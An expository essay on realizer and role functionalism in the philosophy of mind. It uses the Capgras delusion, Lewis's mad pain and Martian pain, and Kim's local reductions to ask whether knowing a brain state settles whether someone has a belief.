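# Realizer Functionalism and Hard Cases of Belief: Does Knowing the Inner State Settle What It Is?

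## What are mental states, roles and realizers?

Realizer functionalism is a theory in the philosophy of mind about what beliefs, pains and other mental states are. Its defenders identify a person's belief with a state inside the person, presumably a brain state. They hold that this state counts as a belief because of the job it does, which is defined by its typical causes and effects. Other philosophers agree about the job but identify the belief with something more abstract than the brain state. The difference is hardly noticeable for most beliefs, but it may become noticeable in odd cases where a person's state does only part of the job of a belief.

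Suppose a woman tells her doctors, sincerely and with conviction, that the man in her house is an impostor who looks exactly like her husband. But she keeps living with him and makes little effort to find the husband she says is missing. Does she believe the man is an impostor, and what would settle the question?

Psychiatrists call this the Capgras delusion, and the combination of firm words and mismatched conduct is a known feature of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009), people typically report their delusions sincerely, though their behavior does not always fit what they report. Some patients do act. Zigic and Aljukic (2025), in *Capgras syndrome in an elderly patient with severe organic comorbidities and aggression*, describe a man of 84 who demanded to see his wife's identity card, threatened to report her to the police, and broke down the bathroom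 door when she hid from him. Few people would hesitate to say that he believed what he said. The woman is harder. The philosopher Tumulty counts Capgras among the clearest examples of states that we are strongly tempted to call beliefs, but that do not look like beliefs on many standard accounts. A state like hers is a hard case: one that informed people hesitate or disagree to classify. (Whether delusions in general are beliefs is a long dispute of its own.)

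### Belief as an attitude

In the philosopher's sense, to believe something is roughly to take it to be the case. The believer need not be thinking about it at the time, and most beliefs are mundane, such as that one has a head or that there is a mug on the desk. What a person believes is a proposition, which is whatever a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are different sentences that express the same proposition. People can also take different stances toward one proposition. One person may hope that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life while another doubts it and a third believes it. Philosophers call these stances propositional attitudes. These definitions follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). In the woman's case, the proposition is clearly that this man is not her husband, but her attitude to it is in doubt.

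Desire is a useful contrast to belief. Someone who believes that it will snow tomorrow is mistaken if it doesn't, while someone who merely wants snow is disappointed but not mistaken. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, meaning that beliefs ought to match the world but desires need not.

The other is imagining, which resembles belief more closely. A person can imagine snow while knowing that none is coming, and can usually stop at will. Noordhof points out in *Delusion and Nondoxasticism* that if a delusion were a kind of imagining, the patient would have potential control over it. Strong feeling does not distinguish imagining from belief, because, as Noordhof also notes, imagining that a friend has had a serious accident already involves the emotions, while merely supposing it need not. But someone who only imagines the accident does not ring the hospital, as someone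 who believed it might.

### Roles and realizers

These contrasts mostly concern what a state does. In *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, the philosopher David Lewis (1966) illustrated this way of thinking with the combination lock on a bicycle chain. Setting the right combination typically puts the lock in the unlocked state, and a gentle pull then typically opens it. This pattern of typical causes and effects is the functional role of being unlocked, and a cyclist can know all of it without knowing anything about what is inside the casing.

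Inside the lock's casing is a row of slotted discs. Setting the combination lines up the slots, and a gentle pull then opens the lock. In this lock, the alignment of the slots is the state that plays the role, or the role's realizer. An electronic lock could have a quite different realizer for much the same role.

The word "typically" matters here because a lock with a rusty bolt may stay shut even when its slots are in line. Lewis's account allows for such exceptions, as long as they are few and the role fits the state in the typical case.

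Pain works the same way, though its role is more complex. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives an admittedly simplistic example. Bodily injury tends to cause pain, which tends to bring on anxiety, a belief that the body has come to some harm, and a desire for the pain to stop. Unless some stronger desire gets in the way, pain also makes people wince or moan. Suppose that in humans the activity of nerve fibers called C-fibers plays this role. Then C-fiber stimulation is the realizer of pain in humans. Philosophers use C-fibers as a stand-in for whatever the real neuroscience turns out to be. Unlike the lock's role, pain's role includes a belief and a desire, which have roles of their own.

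Philosophers often endorse a functional account of belief without listing the causes and effects they have in mind. When they do list them, four links keep coming up:

- Someone who reflects on things she already believes typically comes to believe what plainly follows from them.
- Someone who looks at a red shirt in good light typically comes to believe that the shirt is red.
- Someone who believes that an action will bring about a thing she wants, and who has no overriding contrary desire, typically forms the intention to act.
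- Someone who believes a thing will typically assert it, when conditions favor sincerity.

The woman's state fits the role of belief well on assertion but seems to fit it badly on action, since a wife who wanted her husband back and believed him missing would presumably go and look for him. Perhaps a contrary desire, such as one arising from fear, explains why she doesn't. If not, whether her state counts as a belief depends largely on how much weight each part of that role gets. The philosopher Brian Loar, who worked out the role of belief in unusual detail, gave more weight to perception and action than to inference and assertion. On his weighting, her conduct should count against belief more than her words count for it. Someone who trusts sincere speech above all would reach the opposite conclusion.

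### Functionalism and its rivals

Functionalism is the view that what makes a state a pain, or a belief, is the role it plays and not the material that plays it. It emerged in the 1960s and drew on two older theories, logical behaviorism and mind-brain identity theory. Logical behaviorists took a statement about someone's mind to be a statement about how that person is disposed to behave, so "Henry has a toothache" means something like "Henry is disposed to moan and rub his jaw". But behavior also depends on the rest of a person's mind. A man may believe that it is about to rain and still leave his umbrella at home, because he enjoys singing in the rain. Hilary Putnam reinforced this objection with imaginary "Super-Spartans", who feel pain but have no disposition to show it. Identity theorists identified each type of mental state with a type of brain state. Functionalists agree with them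 that mental states are real inner states with causes and effects, but keep the behaviorists' idea that a mental state is essentially tied to the situations that typically prompt it and the behavior that typically expresses it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* describes functionalism as the most widely accepted theory of mental states among contemporary theorists.

Multiple realizability, the possibility that different physical states play the same role, turned many philosophers against the identity theory. In 1967 Putnam pointed out that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, though their brains differ a great deal. If pain were a single physical-chemical state, all of those brains would have to be capable of that state, and so would the brain of any extraterrestrial that could feel pain. Putnam thought it almost certain that there is no such state.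 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the argument in its simplest form: some mental kinds can have many distinct physical realizers; a kind with many distinct realizers cannot be identical to any one of them; so some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise.

How often this happens in nature is less clear than Putnam suggested. A standard example, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on structures called mushroom bodies in bees. Water, by contrast, is always H2O. Another popular example now looks weaker. Experimenters redirected the optic nerves of ferrets into the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the animals could still see to some extent. This seemed to show that two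 kinds of tissue could support the same ability. Skeptics replied that these ferrets saw much worse than normal ones, and that their auditory cortex had grown some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. If so, the ability was not quite the same, and the tissues were less different than they had seemed. On the sources' own terms, I think the argument against the identity theory survives these objections only as an argument about what is possible, though many philosophers consider that enough.

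Lewis replied that mental states can still be identical to physical states, as long as each identity is restricted to one kind of creature. He gave the example of a lottery with only one winning number, where the number is 03 and the number is also 61. These claims contradict each other as stated, but they are consistent if there is one winning number per week, and it is 03 this week and was 61 last week. Similarly, pain can be one physical state in humans and another in mollusks.

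### What the functionalists disagree about

That reply marks the split between two kinds of functionalism. Realizer functionalism says that a mental state is whatever state plays the role, while role functionalism says that it is the higher-level state of having some state or other that plays the role. In Lewis's example of a bicycle lock, the realizer functionalist takes being unlocked to be the alignment of the slots. The role functionalist takes it to be the condition of having some inner arrangement or other that the right combination brings about and that lets a pull open the lock. An electronic lock with no slots can be in that same condition.

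If C-fiber stimulation plays the pain role in humans and something else plays it in octopuses, then on the realizer view human pain and octopus pain are two different states that share a name because they play the same role. On the role view, a human and an octopus in pain are in the same state.

Role and realizer functionalists disagree less than this suggests. Ned Block argues in *What Is Functionalism?* (2007) that realizer functionalists, whom he calls "functional specifiers", must still give a functional account of what all pains have in common that makes them pains. Lewis had already distinguished the experience, which he identified with the realizer, from the attribute of having that experience, which is the attribute of being in whatever state plays the role. So both camps can agree that the woman believes her husband is an impostor if and only if she has a state that plays the right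 role, but they disagree about what the word "belief" refers to.

Functionalists also disagree about where the description of the role should come from. Analytic functionalism takes it from everyday assumptions about the mind, while psychofunctionalism takes it from scientific psychology. Block, who coined the term "psychofunctionalism", stresses in *What is functionalism?* (1996) that the two produce very different theories. A scientific theory might distinguish depression from sadness or listlessness where common sense does not, and it might leave out buyer's regret if research found no such state. The usual objection to psychofunctionalism is that a role too different from the everyday one would no longer be the role of belief, so psychofunctionalists would have changed the subject.

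Either source of roles can be combined with either view of what the mental state is. Lewis, for instance, combined realizer functionalism with roles drawn from common sense, and devised a method for turning everyday assumptions into definitions.

### Two reasons to hesitate

Suppose a man across the street is wearing a hat, so nobody can tell whether he is bald. He takes it off, and his hair is thin on top and thicker at the sides. An observer could count every strand and still not know whether to call him bald. Removing the hat revealed the facts the observer lacked, but the meaning of "bald" leaves cases like this man's open.

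People can hesitate to classify a mental state for the same two reasons. Epistemic resistance is hesitation due to not knowing some fact about the state. Semantic resistance is hesitation due to the word's meaning, which leaves the case open. More investigation can remove only epistemic resistance, although people can always agree to use the word more strictly from now on.

Fred Dretske, who took beliefs to be inner states with the function of tracking the world, thought that exactly how rich an animal's inner representations must be before it has beliefs was a terminological boundary dispute, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. He did exclude some simple organisms. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere magnetic north tends downward, so the bacteria swim down, away from surface water whose oxygen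 is toxic to them. Dretske would say that the magnets represent the direction of safe water, but he denied that the bacteria have full-fledged beliefs, since they have no integrated set of such systems and do not learn by association. A biologist could know the complete wiring of some animal near the boundary and still hesitate to say that it believes anything, and on Dretske's view there would be no further deep fact to find.

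The woman's doctors may be in either position, or in both. They don't know what inner state lies behind her words, or what that state does when she is alone with the man at breakfast. Learning these facts might end their hesitation, or it might leave them still hesitating, as the hair-counter was. The obvious way to find out is to supply the missing facts and see whether the hesitation goes away. This test is easy for baldness because everyone agrees that the relevant facts are about hair. But people don't agree on which facts matter for belief, so a doctor who still hesitates after a brain scan can always suspect that the scan missed something.

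## How does realizer functionalism decide which state is a belief?

A doctor who still hesitates after the scan needs to know which facts about the woman's brain bear on belief. Realizer functionalists say the relevant facts are those that determine which state plays the role of belief. Lewis and the Australian philosopher David Armstrong developed this answer independently in the 1960s. Lewis supplied the logic, and Armstrong gave the fuller account of the roles, defining mental states mainly by the sorts of behavior they are apt to produce.

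### From the role to the brain state

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, put the core argument in three lines. "Occupant" is his word for a realizer.

- Mental state M is the occupant of role R, because that is what the name "M" means.
- Neural state N is the occupant of role R, as physiologists have found.
- So mental state M is neural state N.

Anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion. Earlier identity theorists had recommended identifying pain with a brain state because this gave a simpler picture of the world, so others could decline to make the identification. Butterfield and Gomes (2020) stress this difference in *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction*.

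The premise about meaning does not mention brains, so even a person who thought that experiences were pulsations of ectoplasm could accept it, as Lewis pointed out in *An Argument for the Identity Theory*. His materialism comes entirely from the other premise. In 1966 nobody could say which neural states played which roles, so he argued for that premise indirectly. He assumed that physical events have only physical explanations, if any. Behavior is physical, so a nonphysical state could then have no effect on it. But experiences, by definition, typically do affect behavior. So experiences must be physical states of some kind, and neural states are the only serious candidates. A dualist who thinks that souls move bodies will reject the assumption.

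Lewis's 1966 argument was about experiences such as pain. He allowed that other mental states might be mere dispositions, with no inner state to identify them with. But he thought it better to treat a supposed disposition as a state defined by its causal role, since such a state can be present even when something stops it from showing. By 1972 he was applying the method to belief too.

On this view, the link between the brain state and the belief is contingent. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson explain in *Four Challenges to Functionalism* that what a state does is not essential to it. So the neural state that is someone's belief that snow is white could have existed without being that belief, if the rest of the brain had used it differently.

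### Defining several mental terms at once

The premise about meaning has an obvious problem. What people do depends on both what they believe and what they want, so describing the role of belief requires mentioning desire, and vice versa. It seems that neither word can get its meaning until the other has one.

Lewis's solution starts from a detective story. A detective tells the people in the drawing room that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. Nobody has heard these names before and the detective doesn't explain them, but everybody understands that they stand for whichever three people did all this. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of no other three people, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. The story can identify all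 three even though X's part in it involves Z and Z's involves X.

Everyday psychology, for Lewis, works like the detective's story, with the names of mental states in place of X, Y and Z. Consider a toy theory about a dog, with two mental terms, "thirst" and "water-belief" (the belief that there is water in the bowl), and four clauses:

1. Going without water for hours typically causes thirst.
2. A full bowl in front of the dog's open eyes typically causes the water-belief.
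3. Thirst and the water-belief together typically cause the dog to go to the bowl and drink.
4. Thirst without the water-belief typically causes the dog to search the house.

Join the clauses with "and" to make one long sentence. In general, a theory that introduces n new terms is a sentence T(t₁, …, tₙ), and here it is T(thirst, water-belief). Next, replace the mental terms with variables to get T(x, y): going without water typically causes x, a full bowl typically causes y, x and y together typically cause drinking, and x without y typically causes searching. No mental words remain. Putting "there are an x and a y such that" in front gives what philosophers call the Ramsey sentence of the theory, after Frank Ramsey. Lewis strengthened it to say that exactly one pair of states fits. The definition then covers both terms together:

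(thirst, water-belief) = the one pair (x, y) such that T(x, y)

Thirst is the first member of that pair and the water-belief is the second. Neither definition depends on having the other one first.

Suppose a neuroscientist examines the dog's brain and finds three groups of cells. Group A becomes active after hours without water. Groups B and C both become active when a full bowl is in view. When A and B are active together, the dog drinks, and when A is active without B, the dog searches. C is usually active too when the dog drinks, but it only makes the dog's mouth water, and the dog drinks just as readily when the neuroscientist silences C. The pair (A, B) fits all four clauses. The pair (A, C) fails because C accompanies drinking without causing it. Given the definition, the dog's thirst is activity in group A and its water-belief is activity in group B, so the neuroscientist has found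 the belief itself and not just something that accompanies it.

The real theory is much longer. In 1972, Lewis proposed collecting all the platitudes about how mental states, stimuli and behavior affect one another, along with ones such as that toothache is a kind of pain. A platitude counts only if it is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that others know it, and so on. The theory does not need a separate term for every possible belief, because Lewis treated belief as a single state that relates people to propositions, much as temperature in centigrade relates objects to numbers. Platitudes about belief, including those that describe its typical links to perception, inference, action and assertion, would therefore begin with something like "for any proposition p".

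In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), Lewis took back the idea that the principles are easy to collect. He came to think that people know them the way they know the grammar of their language. They can tell whether an explanation of someone's conduct makes sense, but they can't write down the rule behind the judgment. That makes the method harder to use on disputed cases, because the disputants lack a full statement of the role of belief.

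Lewis also worried that descriptions of behavior might already assume facts about the mind. "She kicked the ball to her teammate", for example, presupposes something about what she wanted and believed. He suggested saying instead that her body moved in such a way that, given a suitably placed ball and teammate, the ball would have reached the teammate. This description presupposes no beliefs, because a mindless contraption could satisfy it. Lewis did not think anyone should talk this way, only that it was possible.

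### When no state fits exactly

Suppose clause 4 is false, and thirsty dogs who see no water just lie down and wait. Then no pair of states fits the toy theory. On a strict reading of the definition, this one small error would mean that dogs have neither thirst nor water-beliefs, which is absurd.

Lewis had two ways of avoiding this result. The first is to weaken the theory in advance so that it requires only most of the platitudes to hold. With four clauses, "most" means at least three, so the weakened theory is "1, 2 and 3, or 1, 2 and 4, or 1, 3 and 4, or 2, 3 and 4". Groups A and B satisfy the first of these. Lewis's second way is to let a term name a near-realizer, a state that plays most of a role but not all of it, if that state comes near enough and nothing else comes equally near. In the same way, if the detective says that Y went up to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37,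 his story is false as told, but nobody would conclude that Y doesn't exist.

Simple counting treats every clause as equally important, which is implausible for the real theory. Loar, who gave perception and action more weight than assertion, would want some failures to count more than others. Lewis's method can include weights, but they would have to come from elsewhere.

There is also no exact point at which a state is near enough. Lewis gave the example of chemists who thought that burning released a substance called phlogiston, and who used the phrase "dephlogisticated air" for the gas we now call oxygen. He supposed that there was no fact of the matter about whether their phrase named oxygen or, since there is no phlogiston, named nothing. He was willing to say the same about states of mind. It may be neither true nor false that you love someone, although you are definitely in some equivocal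 state that is hard to describe. He attributed such cases to what he called semantic indecision, meaning that speakers have never settled exactly what the word covers.

If no state comes close to filling the role, the word names nothing. Mental terms are defined together, so if everyday psychology as a whole turned out to be badly wrong, none of them would name anything, and people would have no beliefs, pains or desires. Lewis thought this was unlikely because everyday psychology predicts what people do so well.

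He changed his mind about cases where two states fit a role equally well. Suppose that a group of cells D, separate from B, fits the role of the water-belief exactly as well as B does. In 1972 he was inclined to treat "the water-belief" like "the moon of Mars", which names nothing because Mars has two moons. This result is odd, because having two excellent candidates for the belief would leave the dog without it. By 1994 he thought it might be better to call the word ambiguous between B and D. Presumably the dog would then count as having the belief when both are active, and it would be unsettled whether the dog has the belief when only one is.

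### The madman and the Martian

In all these examples, the state fits the role badly in dogs generally. A state might instead fit the role well in nearly everyone but badly in one individual. Elliott, in *Of Mice and Madmen*, warns against confusing these two cases. A totally paralyzed man feels pain but never winces. He is not a counterexample to everyday psychology, which concerns what is typical and leads us to expect a few people like him.

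Lewis's 1980 paper "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" centers on two characters. The madman is a human being whose pain comes from moderate exercise on an empty stomach. The pain turns his mind to mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers, but he has no wish to be rid of it. The Martian behaves as we do when injured, but he has no C-fibers. When someone pinches him, small cavities in his feet fill with fluid. Lewis thought that both characters were possible and could be in pain. A theory that defined pain only by what a state does in the individual would leave out the madman, while one that identified pain with C-fiber stimulation in every creature would leave out the Martian.

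He solved this by making the role relative to a population. A state plays the role of pain for a population if, with few exceptions, it has the typical causes and effects of pain whenever a member is in that state. A creature is in pain if and only if it is in the state that plays the role for the appropriate population. The madman's C-fibers are firing, and C-fiber stimulation plays the role for humans, so he is in pain. The Martian's foot cavities are full, and that state plays the role for Martians, so he is in pain too.

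The same account applies to belief. Lewis's example is a man called Karl, who might believe he is a fool and want to be famous even though nobody who studied Karl alone would ascribe either attitude to him. Karl has both attitudes if he is in the two states that are that belief and that desire in people generally.

Lewis argued that the madman's state would feel like pain, because being pain and feeling painful are the same thing. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, added that part of pain's role is to let us recognize it when it comes again. How the state feels is less of a worry for belief, since believing that one has a head usually feels like nothing in particular.

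Lewis offered four considerations for choosing the appropriate population. It should perhaps be us, since "pain" is our word. It should be a population that the creature belongs to, and preferably one in which the creature is not exceptional. It should also be a natural kind, such as a species. The table shows how these considerations apply to the population Lewis would choose in each case, including that of a mad Martian, who differs from other Martians as the madman differs from us.

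| Creature | Population | Is it us? | Does the creature belong? | Is the creature typical? | Is it a natural kind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madman | Humans | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Martian | Martians | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mad Martian | Martians | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Counting the considerations that favor each population doesn't settle the mad Martian's case, because three populations tie with two each. Two favor Martians. Two favor humans, who are us and are a natural kind. Two also favor the small group of mad Martians, since he belongs to it and is typical of it. So Lewis needs to say that some considerations weigh more than others, or accept that some cases have no answer. As Elliott reads him, Lewis did accept that there need not always be a fact about which population is appropriate.

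In *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide*, Schwitzgebel (2011) describes a strange consequence of making pain depend on a population. He imagines a madman whose state plays the role of pain in most people but the role of hunger in him and a few others. On Lewis's account, the madman is in pain. To get relief, he kills everyone who is not mad in his way. His state plays the role of hunger in everyone who remains, so on Lewis's account his pain has become hunger, even though nothing inside him has changed.

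The example itself can be answered fairly well. Lewis extended the population to past and future people and to people in similar possible worlds, so no killing spree would make the madman typical. But the underlying complaint still applies, because, as Schwitzgebel observes, pain would still depend on distant events that need not have left any trace in the sufferer's nerves. He thinks every option is bizarre, since the alternatives are to deny that mad pain is possible or to deny that Martian pain is possible.

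The oddity is milder for belief, because many philosophers already hold that what a person believes depends partly on her surroundings. Still, realizer functionalism implies that a perfect scan of the woman's brain would not settle whether she believes her husband is an impostor, because her doctors would also have to know what the same state does in other people.

### Too many states that fit

Population-relative roles may create a worse problem, which Elliott illustrates with an example of six mice. According to a very simple theory of mice, every mouse is in one of two mental states, one that typically produces a-like behavior and one that typically produces b-like behavior. Each mouse has five neurons, of types a and b in proportions that vary between mice. Mice 1, 2 and 3 have mostly a-neurons and behave in the a-like way, while mice 4, 5 and 6 have mostly b-neurons and behave in the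 b-like way.

The theory does not require the sensible conclusion that having mostly a-neurons is one mental state and having mostly b-neurons is the other, because it only describes what is typical. If it allows one exception per state, we could just as well group mouse 6 with mice 1 and 2, and mouse 3 with mice 4 and 5, since each group would have only one odd member. Mouse 3 would then be a madman in the b-state rather than a typical case of the a-state. Nothing in the theory favors either grouping, and similar swaps are available for every other mouse, so there is no fact about which state any mouse is in.

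The same argument applies to people. Suppose P is the brain state that plays the role of some belief, and Lennie is in P but George is not. We can define another state, P′, that is exactly like P except that it excludes Lennie's specific way of being in P and includes George's specific way of not being in P. In a population of billions, swapping two people makes no real difference to what is typical, so P′ fits the role as well as P. If the belief is P, Lennie has it, but if it is P′, George has it instead. Elliott repeats this for other people and states, and concludes that anyone could count as having any consistent set of beliefs. This would make every case of belief a hard case, even one as obvious as the belief that one has a head.

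A smaller population would make swaps more noticeable, but Lewis had good reasons for wanting a large one. Nobody has ever held most of the beliefs that people could hold, so there is no actual record of what those beliefs typically do. And secretly making a dozen clones of an eccentric on a remote island should not change what anyone else believes.

Elliott takes the argument to show that the definition needs repair, not that functionalism is false. He considers two repairs at length. The simpler is to prefer whichever grouping has the fewest exceptions. This gives the right answer for the mice, but it also rules out the madman, because there will always be a gerrymandered state that excludes him and so has one fewer exception. Karl could then no longer believe himself a fool, and there would be no point in making roles relative to a population.

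The more promising repair is to prefer natural states to gerrymandered ones. Having mostly a-neurons is a natural way for mice to resemble one another, while "P, but not if you are Lennie" is not a state that any neuroscientist would recognize. Lewis had already used naturalness to restrict which propositions people can believe, but not which brain states can be beliefs. Extending it to brain states has some independent support. *Reduce Them All* (Pober 2022) quotes a passage in which Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson suggest that ordinary people already assume the boundaries between mental states are important, and leave it to scientists to find out where they lie. People treat the boundary between fish and other animals the same way, which is why whales turned out not to be fish. If they are right, the everyday role of belief excludes P′ from the start.

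This seems to answer the argument in outline, but a strong preference for natural states might exclude some people's vision from counting as vision. Brains reorganize themselves after injury, so a region that normally handles one sense may take over another, and the natural neural kind covers only the usual cases. Elliott suggests weighing naturalness against the number of exceptions. But nobody has a precise and objective measure of how natural a brain state is, and if naturalness is only a matter of which states seem similar to us, then what people believe will depend partly on our judgments of similarity.

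### How much of the brain is the belief?

Even once the population is settled and the gerrymandered states are excluded, "the state that plays the role" could still refer to a state of a smaller or larger part of the brain. C-fiber stimulation, the usual stand-in for pain, would do very little by itself. It leads to wincing and worrying only because much of the surrounding nervous system is working too. Wilson (2001), in *Two Views of Realization*, adopts two terms for this distinction from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. A core realizer is the state of the specific part that most obviously does the crucial causal work. A total realizer is a state of the whole relevant system that includes the core realizer and guarantees that the higher-level state is present.

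Wilson's example is a blood pressure of 120/80. The core realizer might be a strong heart together with clogged arteries. These don't guarantee that reading, because it also depends on the capillaries, the veins and the blood. The total realizer is the state of the whole circulatory system that guarantees it. This doesn't include hair color or the oxygen in the room, although a person without oxygen would soon have no blood pressure.

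Pober argues that mental states are core realizers, and he compares them to digital video displays. An old cathode-ray television and a liquid-crystal screen have very different machinery, but each contains a component that displays by lighting up pixels. If the display is that component, the two displays may be of one physical kind despite the different machinery around them. Pober uses this comparison to answer the objection from multiple realization. He also draws on both sources of roles. On his view, a belief is a state that scientific psychologists describe, and it counts as a belief because it is the core realizer of the everyday role.

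Pober removes an apparent difference by looking at less of the machine, but Lewis sometimes removed one by looking at more of it. In *Reduction of Mind* he imagined two calculators of the same design, each with a switch that determines whether the carried digit goes into register A or register B. Even if the switches are set differently, Lewis recommended saying that the same state plays the role in both machines, rather than a different state in each. It is a state of the register that the switch selects, or equivalently a state of a part big enough to contain the switch and both registers.

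Deciding where the core stops also takes more than inspecting the system. Wilson points out that which part seems crucial depends on what the investigator already knows and what she is asking. A cardiologist and a specialist in blood disorders might pick different parts of the same circulatory system.

The choice between core and total realizers could decide whether the woman with the Capgras delusion has the belief she states. Suppose that when most people believe someone is an impostor, a certain pattern of activity in memory drives both what they say and what they plan. She has this pattern too, but damage elsewhere has cut it off from planning, so it drives only her speech. If the belief is the core realizer, and the pattern is the core, then she has the belief, but it lacks some of its usual effects, as with the madman's pain. If the belief is the total realizer, which includes the working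 connection to planning, then she doesn't have it. Her doctors could therefore agree on every detail of the damage and still disagree about whether she has the belief.

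## Why do other functionalists say the role itself is the mental state?

Role functionalists identify believing with having some state or other that plays the role, whether that state involves a few cells or most of the brain. They therefore do not need to decide how much of the woman's brain is the belief. But they prefer the role mainly because of what different creatures share.

### What makes two pains both pains?

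Lewis said that pain could be one physical state in humans and another in mollusks. Role functionalists say that a person and an octopus who are both in pain are still in the same mental state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a key motivation for functionalism was the idea that creatures literally share a mental state when their inner states play the same role. Realizer functionalists seem to give up this idea, a difficulty that Pober calls the generality problem.

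Most right-handed people use the left half of the brain for language, but Block and Fodor (1972) point out in *What Psychological States are Not* that an injury early in life can cause language to develop in the right half instead. If beliefs can also depend on different parts of the brain in different people, then two people who both believe that today is Tuesday could be in different mental states on the realizer view.

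Lewis replies that the person and the octopus share the attribute of having pain, which he distinguishes from pain itself. Block's example of sleeping pills in *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground* makes this distinction seem less strange. Phenobarbital and diazepam both cause sleep but have different chemical structures. Which property causes sleep depends on the pill, just as what Lewis calls "pain" depends on the creature. But both pills have some structure or other that causes sleep, and having such a structure corresponds to having pain.

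General remarks such as "pain is distracting" are awkward for Lewis because they don't specify a kind of creature, so it is unclear which state "pain" refers to. But people also say that the president lives in the White House without having a particular president in mind, and Block suggests that the two remarks may have the same explanation.

Block's more serious complaint is that Lewis's answer to the generality problem isn't a physicalist one. Lewis thought everything that exists is physical, but on his account all pains are pains because of their role. Block compares this to what makes something an adding machine. Even if some adding machines ran on souls, they would be adding machines because their states function so as to add. He finds this kind of answer inadequate for feelings, because if two creatures feel exactly alike, a physicalist ought to be able to point to a physical similarity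 that explains it. He is willing to accept it for a trait like gregariousness. Belief usually has no particular feel, so it seems closer to gregariousness than to pain, and the complaint has less force against Lewis's account of belief.

### Kim's local reductions

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Jaegwon Kim (1992) questions whether pain in general is a proper scientific kind. He compares it with jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose someone discovers that millions of green jade samples were all jadeite. The samples are excellent evidence that jadeite is green, but they aren't evidence about nephrite, so they don't support the claim that all jade is green in the way people had assumed.

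Kim thinks the same could happen with pain. Experiments on humans might show that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. If this is due to the way human brains work, it gives little reason to expect the same of Martians, whose brains work quite differently. He concludes that if mental states have realizers as varied as most functionalists suppose, psychology cannot be a single science that covers every creature with a mind. There could still be separate sciences of human and Martian psychology.

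Kim acknowledges in a note that the argument is weaker for generalizations that help to define a state. If crows have water-beliefs as the toy theory about dogs defines them, then thirsty crows with these beliefs must typically drink, because otherwise they would not have those states. But if researchers found that water-beliefs in dogs fade overnight, they could not assume the same of crows.

On Kim's view, scientists can still explain mental states physically, but for one kind of creature at a time. He calls such explanations local reductions. One clause of the toy theory was that thirst and the water-belief together typically cause drinking. To explain this clause in dogs, a neuroscientist needs two "bridge laws" that connect mental states to neural ones:

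- If a creature is a dog, it is thirsty if and only if group A is active.
- If a creature is a dog, it has the water-belief if and only if group B is active.

She also needs the neural fact that activity in A and B together typically causes dogs to drink. It follows that thirst and the water-belief typically cause dogs to drink. If crows use different cells, she needs new bridge laws for them. The laws have the general form S → (M ↔ P), where S is a kind of creature, M is a mental state and P is a physical state.

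An obvious objection is that brains differ even within a species, and that one person's brain changes with age and injury. Kim replies that neuroscientists wouldn't look for the neural basis of mental states in humans if they expected huge differences between individuals. Even if they were wrong, each person's psychology would still reduce to that person's own neurobiology, though the research might no longer be worth doing.

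Kim gives two options for what pain in general could be, and doesn't much like either. One is to identify it with the disjunctive property of being in the human state, or the reptile state, or the Martian state, and so on. Block's sleeping pill example shows what is wrong with this. Suppose phenobarbital and diazepam were the only drugs that caused sleep. If there had been a third, it would have been a sleeping drug too, even though it wasn't on the list. We could add "or anything else that causes sleep", but then we would be defining sleeping drugs by their role again. Block and Fodor also object that one physical state may realize different mental states at different times. If the same state were on the lists for both pain and hunger, anyone in that state would have to be both in pain and hungry.

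Kim could instead say that there is a general concept of pain but no general property that it picks out. Individual pains would still exist, just as tables exist even though no science has laws about tables as such. David (1997), in *Kim's Functionalism*, uses jade to contrast this view with role functionalism. A role functionalist would count three kinds (jadeite, nephrite and jade), while Kim would count two kinds and a concept. David suggests asking whether the role describes the things themselves or only how people recognize them. The roles of mental states begin with what happens to the senses and end with behavior, and people use both as evidence when they ascribe mental states to others. He thinks this gives Kim at least the beginning of a case.

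Lewis and Kim can both say that human and octopus pains have the same pattern of causes and effects. Kim adds that functionalists have no right to demand any further similarity, because their own theory implies that pains need not have anything intrinsic in common. The generality argument shows that realizer functionalists use "pain" in an inconvenient way, but it doesn't show that they have overlooked anything that pains share.

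### Do role states cause anything?

Causation is the main problem for role functionalists. When an opera singer's high note shatters a glass, the words she is singing have a meaning, but the glass breaks because of the note's volume and frequency. Critics worry that role properties have as little to do with behavior as the meaning of the words has to do with the glass. Suppose a man believes that it is raining and picks up his umbrella. The critics' argument, which philosophers call the causal exclusion argument, can be put like this:

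1. The movement of the man's arm has a complete neural cause.
2. The role state, which is having some state or other that plays the role of believing that it is raining, is not identical to any neural state.
3. Events don't regularly have two separate complete causes.
4. So the role state does not cause the arm to move.

If the belief is the role state, it follows that the man's belief doesn't make him pick up the umbrella. This would be a strange result for functionalists, who define beliefs partly by what they cause. Realizer functionalists avoid it by identifying the belief with the neural cause. Role functionalists accept the second premise, so they have to reject another part of the argument.

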